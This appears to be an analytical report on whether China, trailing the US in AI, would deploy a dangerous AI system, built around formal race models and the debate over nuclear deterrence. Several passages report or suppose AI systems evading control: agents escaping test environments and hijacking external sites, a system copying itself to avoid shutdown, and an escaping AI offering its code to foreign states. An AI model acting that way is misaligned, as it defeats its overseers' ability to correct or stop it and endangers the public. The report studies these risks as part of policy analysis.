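# Would a Trailing Great Power Gamble on Dangerous AI? China, the United States and the Evidence on State Risk-Taking

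## The question, and where the United States and China stand in AI

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and the United States is ahead. Many Americans fear that China will overtake them. A separate worry is what China might do while it is still behind. Suppose China's leaders come to believe the American lead is about to become permanent. Chinese engineers have a new system that might close the gap, but they warn that it might also escape their control, which would harm China along with everyone else. Would Beijing use it?

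### What the gamble would consist of

The choice would arise only with AI much more powerful than today's. *Superintelligence* usually means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. It does not exist yet, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how it could arrive quickly. AI systems already play a crucial part in AI engineering. If they become good enough to design their own successors, each generation could build a better one in less time. People in the field call this an intelligence explosion, or recursive self-improvement.

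Some writers think the first country to go through it would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals. For instance, that country might find and destroy an enemy's missile submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence, and either would cancel a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. But states act on what they expect, so Beijing's view matters more than Fearon's for predicting China's behaviour.

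*Loss of control* means an AI system pursuing aims its makers did not intend, in a way they can no longer stop. The danger comes from how engineers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a central method, they reward a system for doing what they want but learn little about why it does so. Many different aims could produce the same good behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards. Shutting the system down may not work either. A shutdown would thwart almost any aim it had, so a capable system would have reason to copy itself elsewhere first. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

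Minor versions of this have already occurred. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes how agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. It also paused its training runs and cancelled a release, but it might not have been able to do so with a superintelligence, and the damage would be unlikely to stop at one country's border. The result would be a *shared disaster*, one that ruins both the state that caused it and its rival. This differs from most military gambles, in which one side's ruin is the other side's victory.

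"Deploying" such a system could mean using it for AI research inside its own data centre, to help build the next system, rather than connecting it to weapons. This may be the most tempting use and the least visible. Many people in the industry already worry about it. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated research.

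A government could also give the system military or cyber tasks. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, finds that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. Remler adds that China's army envisions "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI shortens the time for decisions.

Or a developer could publish the system's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone could download and run it. Leading Chinese developers routinely do this, and nobody can recall a model once it is out. But publishing the weights makes little sense as a way to win a race, because American companies could download the system too, so a release is more likely to be reckless than to be a bid for dominance.

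A stranger possibility is that a trailing state might gamble on an AI it had not built. In 2016 Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, imagined that an AI trying to escape its makers might send its code to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and promise to help them achieve world domination.

In all these cases, *gamble* means that a government deploys an AI system while believing that the system carries a serious chance of catastrophe for itself as well as a chance of victory. Without that belief, a disaster is an accident if engineers tested the system properly but wrongly judged it safe, and negligence if nobody tested it or the engineers' warnings never reached the people in charge. Going to war is also a knowing risk, but the danger there depends on how the enemy responds, which threats and bargains can influence. Rendall and colleagues treat a preventive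 attack on a rival's AI programme as a separate problem. They doubt that one is likely, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

Writers on China often conflate negligence with deliberate gambling. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes an earlier CNAS report which warned that AI catastrophes were especially likely to originate in China. Most of the reasons in the quoted passages concern negligence: mismanaged disasters, censorship of news about accidents, and heavy-handed campaigns to force technological breakthroughs. Only one concerns gambling, the claim that nations which see themselves as slightly behind are "willing to absorb the greatest risks to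 catch up in tech races". The difference matters in practice because better information would help a negligent government but would not restrain one that already knew the risk and accepted it.

### The argument in five premises

For China to gamble in this sense, five things would have to be true.

1. China's leadership believes that AI can be decisive, so that a country which is behind at the crucial moment stays behind.
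2. It believes that its own dangerous system might work, and might work in time.
3. It sees no better option, such as catching up more slowly, copying American advances or striking a bargain.
4. It prefers a chance of ruin to losing.
5. The people who decide can act on that preference without anyone stopping them.

The argument needs all five premises to hold at the same time. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the conclusion would have about a 17% chance. They are not really independent, because a leadership convinced that AI will settle everything will find slow catching-up less attractive and may talk itself into trusting a doubtful system. The true figure would therefore probably be higher, but still well below the confidence people sometimes express in the conclusion.

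The CNAS sentence about nations slightly behind comes close to asserting the whole argument. It is a claim about history, so one can test it against cases. Other writers have asserted parts of the argument. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, holds that AI will soon be powerful enough "to alter the balance of power among nations". That is an American company's view, whereas the first premise is about Beijing's. Remler addresses Beijing's view more directly, writing that the Chinese Communist Party has treated technology as central to great-power competition since at least 1978 and that Xi Jinping calls it "the main arena of international competition". On the fifth premise, Remler observes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or the political space to refuse a request from the party. This makes it unlikely that a firm could veto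 a gamble, but leaves open whether people inside the party could.

The doubters mostly attack the first premise. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that the Chinese "don't really believe" in recursive self-improvement or superintelligence, though the head of the AI company DeepSeek is a notable exception. It says they plan to "fast follow", spending about ten years catching up in chip production and accepting models a year or two behind the American ones in the meantime. They expect to win by putting those models to work in factories, robots and drones. If that is right, the third premise fails too, because Beijing already has an option it likes better than gambling. This account of the race draws largely on private conversations, so it deserves some caution, but Brookings, another Washington think tank, similarly says that Chinese policymakers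 care more about efficient models, wide adoption and integration than about a single race to human-level AI. Rendall and colleagues also write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

Beijing has so far been indifferent to the prospect of a permanent American lead, but this is evidence only about a time when no such lead seems close. A visible intelligence explosion in an American laboratory could change minds in Beijing within weeks, and in the scenario something like this has already happened.

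The fourth premise is also in doubt. The post that opened the forum discussion argues that China cares about its own security and territory, and has little interest in dominating the world except to keep other powers from threatening it. A government with those aims would have a great deal to lose from a shared disaster. But the writer claims no expertise on China, and one commenter reports moving towards the more hawkish view after reading the CNAS report. The expert literature is also limited. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) concedes that the effect of human-level AI on competition between the two countries has received "comparatively less rigorous attention" than the technology itself.

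### The gap in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, combines many tests of models into a single score. On that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. *America and China*, Dan Wang's November 2026 essay for the Hoover Institution in Freedom Frequency, puts the American lead at six to nine months. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, gave the same range and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

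Others see a much closer race. A 2026 Stanford University study, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, found that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that when the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, analysts thought it could narrow the gap within "weeks". The evidence from its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is mixed and depends a good deal on the index used. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with an American model, but that on another index it still trailed the best closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) by 11 to 12 points.

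Public releases probably make the American lead look smaller than it is. American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead to account for this.

According to the same article, Chinese developers keep up partly by "drafting" behind American ones. They train on the outputs of American models (a practice called distillation), adopt methods that American laboratories have already proved, and buy specialised data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. This matters for whether a gamble could succeed, because drafting helps developers stay close but is a poor way to overtake. To close the gap for good, a Chinese system would have to improve on its own,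 which takes computing capacity, the area where China is weakest.

The clearest illustration is the data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, which is run by Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity for Epoch AI. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs, inferred how much electricity the computers could draw, and used Huawei's sales record to estimate which chips were there. They put the capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a chip from the American firm Nvidia that is commonly used as a yardstick. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

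The method gives a wide range, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top figure would give Horinger only about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined closely, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

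National totals are a useful check, because comparing individual sites can mislead. Wang gives the United States about seven times China's computing capacity, and Parrack about nine times. ChinaTalk cites an estimate of sixteen times from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, but that estimate compares leading laboratories rather than countries and includes capacity that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The gap is unlikely to close soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, mainly because of American export controls.

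More computing capacity does not speed up research in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the capacity of a Chinese counterpart, but that this may make its research only 1.9 times as fast. The second premise therefore remains somewhat plausible. A Chinese laboratory with a system good enough to automate research would progress at about half the pace of an American laboratory with an equally capable system, and Beijing might improve the odds by pooling the capacity of several companies. But the Chinese effort would still start behind and progress more slowly, so it would need either a real breakthrough or an American pause to catch up.

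In most other respects China's position is getting stronger. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. However, industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and electricity cannot replace missing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, China already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure such as solar power and high-speed rail. A second Brookings article argues that the rate of progress matters as much as the gap at any one time, and that two countries only months apart are effectively in "a dead heat".

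China is therefore a *rising power*, a state whose overall power is growing relative to others, facing a *hegemon*, the currently dominant state. But it trails the United States in the one technology that might settle the contest. A rising power can usually wait, because it expects to be stronger next year, but waiting is riskier for China if it expects the AI race to end soon.

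## The odds at which a losing state should gamble

Suppose the race is about to end and Beijing expects to lose. Whether a dangerous system is then worth using depends on how likely it is to win the race, how likely it is to cause a disaster, and how bad losing would be compared with that disaster. The last is the hardest to estimate, and it can matter more than the other two.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, put the possible outcomes on a single scale. Victory is worth 0, a shared disaster is worth −1, and losing to the rival is worth −e, where e is the *enmity* between the two states. Enmity can be read as the largest risk of disaster a state would accept to avoid certain defeat. A state with e = 0.3 would just be willing to swap certain defeat for a 30% chance of shared disaster and a 70% chance of victory. The name is slightly misleading, because e covers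 anything that makes losing bad, including fear of what the winner would do. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon, but that Russia might.

### If defeat is otherwise certain

Say the gamble wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d. The rest of the time it simply fails, and the state loses anyway. The gamble is then worth −d − e(1 − w − d), while doing nothing is worth −e. Gambling is the better choice when

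−d − e(1 − w − d) > −e

which rearranges to

d/w < e/(1 − e).

So the more a state dreads defeat, the more risk of disaster it should accept for each percentage point of chance at victory. If a system has a 20% chance of winning (w = 0.2), the state should tolerate a risk of disaster of up to about 9% at e = 0.3 and up to 20% at e = 0.5. From e = 0.8 there is no limit, and the state would use the system even if every failure meant disaster.

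The formula gives these limits on d for other values:

| Enmity (e) | 5% chance of winning | 20% chance of winning | 40% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 47% | no limit |
| 0.9 | 45% | no limit | no limit |

Only the ratio of d to w matters, so a long shot can still be worth taking. At e = 0.5, a system with a 1% chance of winning is worth using if the chance of disaster is below 1%. In practice, few long shots may be that safe, because a system able to overturn a rival's lead would have to be very powerful, and that power would make losing control of it dangerous.

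### What waiting is worth

Few states are certain to lose, and even a losing state may have something to hope for. Write −v for the value of waiting, meaning what the trailing state can expect if it does not gamble now. The gamble is better when −d − e(1 − w − d) > −v, so the limit becomes

d < (v − e(1 − w))/(1 − e).

At e = 0.5 and w = 0.2, a small improvement in v, from 0.5 to 0.4, lowers this limit from 0.2 to 0. Waiting is worth −0.4 if it offers a 20% chance of winning safely later, or if a bargain with the rival would make defeat one-fifth less bad. More generally, if waiting wins safely with probability p, the rule becomes d/(w − p) < e/(1 − e). Only the chance of victory that the gamble adds counts, so a system that wins 20% of the time is worthless to a state that could win just as often by waiting.

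Some writers think waiting would be worth very little by then. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI will also improve the fastest, so the lead can only grow. If that is right, p is close to zero and v is close to e. The same gamble would also get worse with each month of waiting, because the state would be using the same system against a stronger rival. A state that meant to gamble should therefore do it early.

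The formula also favors gambling by assuming that a failed gamble leaves the state no worse off than defeat. The leading state might retaliate, or the system might do serious damage at home short of full disaster. Suppose failure is worth −0.6 instead of −0.5. With e = 0.5, w = 0.2 and certain defeat as the alternative, the tolerable risk drops from 0.2 to 0.05. If failure is worth −0.625 or worse, no gamble with those odds is worth taking. At middling values of e, a slightly better alternative or a slightly worse failure is therefore enough to make gambling a bad choice.

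The limit on d is higher if the leading state might cause the disaster itself. Let r be the chance that it does so if the trailing state holds back and loses the race. Waiting is then worth −(r + (1 − r)e), which is −0.6 when e = 0.5 and r = 0.2. Suppose a successful gamble would shut down the leading state's project and a failed one would leave it running. The trailing state then gets −0.6 whether it waits or tries and fails, so 0.6 replaces e in the first formula. With w = 0.2, the limit on d rises from 0.2 to 0.3. At r = 0.6, the limit disappears.

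This holds only if winning would prevent the other side's disaster. If the American system would escape whatever China did, r affects both choices equally and drops out, and the limit returns to 0.2. Expecting a rival to destroy everyone is therefore a reason to gamble only if building the system first would prevent it. Anyone who trusts their own engineers more than the rival's can make that argument.

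### "Better dead than red"

Officials in an AI race might see losing as nearly as bad as ruin. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "better dead than red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seems unacceptable.

Officials could reach that conclusion without believing the slogan. If a state faces certain defeat without the system, and using it carries a 10% risk of disaster and a 50% chance of winning, the state should accept the risk as long as e is above 0.17. It could therefore accept even if it thought disaster almost six times as bad as defeat. The threshold for e rises to 0.33 if the chance of winning is 20%, and to 0.67 if it is 5%. The fourth premise, that China would prefer a chance of ruin to losing, is therefore easier to satisfy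 than it sounds, provided the system has a decent chance of working.

Taken literally, the slogan means that e is above 1. At e = 1, defeat is as bad as disaster, so any chance of winning justifies any risk of disaster. Above 1, the state would rather ruin both countries than lose, so it would use a dangerous system even if that system had no chance of winning. Stafford and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that e is below 1. Their example is two rival leaders who would each prefer the other's hegemony to a nuclear war that annihilated both countries.

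That assumption seems right for most governments, since a defeated country usually still has its people, its cities and some prospect of recovery. The argument for a higher e is that defeat by AI would be different. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country facing the only owner of superintelligence to the Aztecs facing the Spanish. A government that believed this could reasonably put e at 0.8 or 0.9.

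But anyone who believes that AI will be that powerful should also expect a worse disaster if it escapes. If loss of control means human extinction rather than, say, a wrecked economy, the worst outcome is further below defeat and e is smaller. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) scores a safe victory as 1, a total defeat as 0 and an uncontrolled superintelligence as −C, where C can be greater than 1. In this report's terms, e is then 1/(1 + C). It is 0.5 if disaster is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory, and 0.2 if disaster is four times as far below. A belief in superintelligence therefore raises the stakes of the race as well as the stakes of losing control, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

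Slogans are also poor evidence of what a government would do. A state gains by appearing more willing to accept destruction than it is, because its rivals may then back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast the slogan with the caution of Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. When his colleague Robert Oppenheimer asked what risk of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, Compton said three in a million. The two men discussed the danger in 1942, when the Americans feared that Germany was building a bomb too. Compton wrote in his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. That is almost the reverse of the slogan, from someone who believed he was in a race. But Compton was a scientist, not a head of government, and the Americans never had to give anything up to stay within his limit, because calculations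 put the risk below it and the bomb test went ahead.

### The first race models

So far the rival's behaviour has been fixed, but two states in a race respond to each other. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first to model this for superintelligence. In the model, each team chooses how much safety to build in. Safety slows a team down, and the winner's level of safety determines whether the world survives. The danger grows with the number of teams and the enmity between them, and is greatest when the teams are close together in the race. Roussel and colleagues also highlight a less expected result, that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely.

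In that model each team decides only once, so it cannot wait to see whether it catches up, although waiting matters a great deal in the calculations above. Stafford and colleagues add the option to wait. They mark their paper as a preliminary draft, but of these models, theirs deals most directly with when a trailing state gambles.

### When a trailing state is more dangerous than an equal

In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states compete over many periods to be first to use a new technology successfully. Each state has a *knowledge level* of 1, 2 or 3, which both states can see. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

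In each period, each state decides whether to use the technology and, if so, how capable a version to use, up to its own knowledge level. A more capable version makes the state more likely to win, but the risk of disaster depends on the gap between what the state knows and what it uses. A state runs the *full* risk if it uses the most capable version it can build, and a smaller *partial* risk if it uses a version one level below its knowledge. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer fail or cause a disaster.

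If both states act in the same period, the one with the more capable version gets the first try, and a coin toss settles ties. An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. If it achieves nothing, the other state tries if it has also chosen to act, and otherwise play moves to the next period.

The important case is when the leading state is at level 2 and the trailing state is at level 1. The leading state has a fairly safe option because it can use a level 1 version that it understands well. The only version the trailing state can build is at the limit of its knowledge, so the same capability is more dangerous when that state uses it. If the trailing state catches up, it gains the safer option too.

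Whether it would wait until then depends on enmity multiplied by L, according to Proposition 2, the paper's main result on this question. L is what Stafford and colleagues call *low-tech performance*, the chance that an attempt with a level 1 version ends the race, whether in victory or disaster.

When e × L is at or below twice the partial risk, neither state uses the technology before mastering it, and there is no danger. This threshold comes from the case where the states are level. If both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so waiting is worth −e/2. A cautious attempt removes that expected loss with probability L, so it is worth making only if L × e/2 is larger than the partial risk.

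Between that point and a second, higher threshold, two evenly matched states both start using the cautious version. A trailing state still holds back because its own attempt would be too risky, so in this range a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one.

Above the second threshold, the trailing state gambles. The total risk of disaster is then higher than when the two states are level, and it falls if the trailing state catches up. The leading state may respond by taking more risk too, hoping to end the race before its rival ruins both.

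The second threshold is closely related to the simple condition from earlier, d/w < e/(1 − e), which is equivalent to e(w + d) > d. For a trailing state, w + d equals L, so the left side is eL. Proposition 2 also has eL on the left, but its threshold takes into account what might happen in later periods as well.

Stafford and colleagues compare the competitors to runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck have little reason to cut a corner if they might be caught, and those far behind give up. Runners who are behind but could still win by cheating are the most tempted to do it.

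They prove the result only when the partial risk is low, the full risk is middling, and technical progress is either slow enough or fast enough. Their numerical checks suggest that it holds more widely. It also holds with more than two states, and a similar pattern appears when even level 3 is not safe.

Even so, the dangerous region can be small. In the paper's example for Proposition 2, an attempt by the trailing state carries an 11% risk of disaster. The paper's other assumptions cap L at 15%, so the attempt wins at most 4% of the time. By the simple condition, the state would gamble only if e exceeded about 0.73. If the attempt settled the race half the time at the same risk, e would only have to exceed 0.22. The danger from a trailing state therefore depends mainly on how good its system is, and much less on how hostile the state is.

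China's place in this scheme is unclear. Its models are months behind, which suggests it is a capable trailing state, but its shortage of computing capacity suggests it would struggle to win even if it acted recklessly.

### Why a safer system can raise the total risk

By the same reasoning, making an AI system safer can increase the total risk of disaster. At e = 0.5 and w = 0.2, a state facing certain defeat leaves a system with a 25% risk of disaster switched off. If its engineers reduce that risk to 15%, the state uses the system, and the risk it poses rises from zero to 15%. Only further improvements bring the total risk back down.

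Stafford and colleagues call this *risk compensation*. In their full model, with e = 0.3 and attempts at level 1 that settle the race half the time, the trailing state holds back as long as the full risk is above about 17%. The simple condition gives a limit of 15%. The trailing state accepts slightly more risk in the full model, presumably because waiting exposes it to disasters as well as defeat. Above about 20%, the leading state holds back too, and the states use only the cautious version if they draw level. Below about 17%, both use the most capable version they have, whether ahead, behind or level.

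A safety advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make two fairly careful states reckless. Stafford and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen with autonomous weapons. Major militaries have so far not fielded them for fear of terrible mistakes, but modest safety improvements might persuade them to do so while substantial risks remained.

The problem is smaller where enmity is high. States that dread losing would use the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer helps. The effect of a partial fix on China therefore depends on how willing Beijing already is to gamble. If it is almost willing, a partial fix could lead it to gamble.

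### Does distance discourage a trailing state?

Roussel and colleagues reach a different conclusion about states that are far behind. In their model, each state either pauses or races. Racing raises a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. One of the four situations they describe, "Subversion", resembles the scenario in this report. The leading state pauses because it expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, and the trailing state uses the opening to race.

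Suppose the leading state would win nine times in ten if both paused. With the values the paper uses for a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, racing against a paused rival raises the trailing state's chance of coming first from 10% to about 33%. On the scale used here, the trailing state should race if e is above roughly 0.21. The leading state should keep pausing even then, as long as e is below roughly 0.51, so Subversion does not require extreme hatred. If the two states were level, neither should break a mutual pause unless e were above about 0.39, so falling further behind makes a state more willing to race.

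This is the opposite of what Stafford and colleagues find for distant states, because the two papers treat failure differently. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state can cause a disaster only if it wins the race. A hopeless attempt therefore carries no risk of disaster, and the state has no reason to give up. In Stafford and colleagues' model, any attempt can end in disaster, even one with almost no chance of success.

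Which is more realistic depends on the AI system. A system too weak to beat the leading state's AI may also be too weak to escape permanent control, which supports Roussel and colleagues' view. But a system could do enormous damage without being the best, and defending against it may be harder than building it. The truth is probably in between, with being further behind discouraging a gamble less than Stafford and colleagues suggest.

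Fast development is also not always a gamble. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose danger to the world depends only on how far the more advanced one is ahead of safety research. When the risk is high enough, there is a stable pattern in which the leading firm stops at a chosen distance and waits, while the trailing firm keeps going at full speed. The trailing firm adds no danger until it catches up, because its rival has already covered the same ground. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If they do, China could race for years without being reckless. Its willingness to gamble would be tested when it caught up with the United States, or when it tried a dangerous route that nobody had taken before.

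### Racing when the prize is worth less than nothing

Several recent papers model why anyone would race towards something they consider dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide their resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across a wide range of mental work. In the model, firms put more into speed and less into safety as the number of competitors grows. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

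Dziuda explains the logic in a UChicago Harris article (2026). A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This argument resembles the earlier case in which the leading state might cause the disaster itself, and it has the same weakness, because joining can add to the total risk even if staying out would not make the firm safe. The result also depends on there being many competitors. A contest between two governments has fewer, although each government has several companies racing under it.

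In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are both speeding up AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe, even though great uncertainty is a reason to delay under the standard theory of investment. Tan explains the race as a preemption game, in which each side moves early for fear that the other will move first. But investment is weak evidence of a willingness to gamble, because a country can build data centres and still refuse to use a system that its engineers think will escape.

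Researchers also disagree about what kind of game the race is. It may be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon use that framework in a model for the research organisation RAND, where each state weighs the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks of accelerating.

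*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) takes the opposite view. It assumes that superintelligence would be decisive and that states put survival first, and concludes from this that racing is self-defeating. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

That is reassuring for two equal states but less so for one that is behind. A mutual pause preserves the leading state's advantage, so the trailing state could dislike the deal even if it trusted its rival completely. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a possible remedy, in which the trailing state gives up one technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. This bargain improves v in the formula.

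### Knowing where the rival stands

A state also has to judge how far behind it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states that may or may not know each other's capabilities. They find that states compete less when they discover a wide gap, because the one behind sees little point in cutting corners, but have more reason to cut corners when they discover they are close.

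Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of victory. The AI race fits that description if, as some American officials believe, a few months' advantage could decide the outcome.

Secrecy also makes restraint harder. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm hide its latest capabilities for a fixed period before release. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can react, which makes breaking a mutual slowdown more tempting. American companies already keep their strongest models private for months, so Beijing might be unable to tell whether an apparent pause was real and might assume it was not.

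### How far to trust the calculation

All these models assume the players know probabilities that no real government would know. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. A Chinese government facing a particular system might hear estimates of d from 5% to 40%. At e = 0.5 and w = 0.2, the limit is 20%, which falls within that range, so it could reasonably choose either to gamble or not.

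Errors in estimating the risk would probably make a state more likely to gamble, because a state that uses a system whenever the estimated risk is below its limit will go ahead most often when the estimate is too low. Rendall and colleagues mention a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors judge separately whether something is safe and the least cautious one determines the outcome. The same can happen inside a country if several laboratories report to a government that badly wants good news. But uncertainty can also be a reason to wait, if a few more months of testing would show whether the system was safe.

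The models also treat each state as a single person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that officials and parties play their own games inside the national one. The formula still works if e describes whoever decides, but that person's e may differ from the country's. A ruler who expected to lose power after a national defeat would have more to fear from losing than most citizens, while an official with a comfortable life and a family might have less to fear.

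Symmetry is a more serious problem for applying the results to China. Stafford and colleagues assume that both states have the same enmity, face the same risks and learn at the same speed. China has far less computing capacity than the United States, so it would probably learn more slowly. Slower learning makes waiting less attractive, which favours a gamble, but it also makes the gamble less likely to work. The model does not show which effect is stronger.

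The two states may also differ in enmity. If American officials dread losing more than Chinese officials do, the United States might be more reckless than China, even with the lead and the safer technology.

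## What the gamble could win, and what a trailing state could do instead

The calculations so far assume that the winner of an AI race could dominate the loser, and that a dangerous system has some chance of making the trailing state the winner. People dispute both assumptions. The dispute over the first is mostly about nuclear weapons, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities is hard to dominate.

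### The case that superintelligence would be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His definition, which Mateusz quotes in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, requires advantages large enough for "complete world domination". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence would provide an advantage that large.

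Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage that a lead in AI could bring. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then give as great an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq, and in a fast intelligence explosion a few months might be enough.

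Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to hold even against a country that has them. Better sensors would find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones would cross its borders and sabotage its warheads, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile it had left.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more modest case that does not depend on superintelligence. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake of a submerged submarine, lasers can detect one down to about 200 metres, and underwater drones could then follow it. Pimpale argues that cost is the main obstacle both to tracking submarines everywhere at once and to missile defence. If stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, the defender loses the spending contest, but it would win if AI cut the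 interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles cost as much as before.

The numbers do not quite support this. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall in military costs by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. At the two American launch companies Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so automating all of that work would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts.

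### Why nuclear deterrence might survive

James Fearon sets out the opposing case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To escape nuclear retaliation, an attacker must either destroy all of its enemy's weapons at once or stop every one the enemy launches. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

Submarines are the hardest to find. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, two specialists in technology and security, explained that seawater blocks radar and that modern submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack fails if it misses even one submarine. The defender can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a suggestion that China could even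 station missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, where an enemy navy could not reach them.

Similar tricks would work against a missile shield. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, and decoys are cheap. Even a perfect shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by another route, and Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out. A state can guard its command system against hacking by disconnecting the important parts from outside networks. An attack that got through would probably disable the system only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Fearon admits to having no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge.

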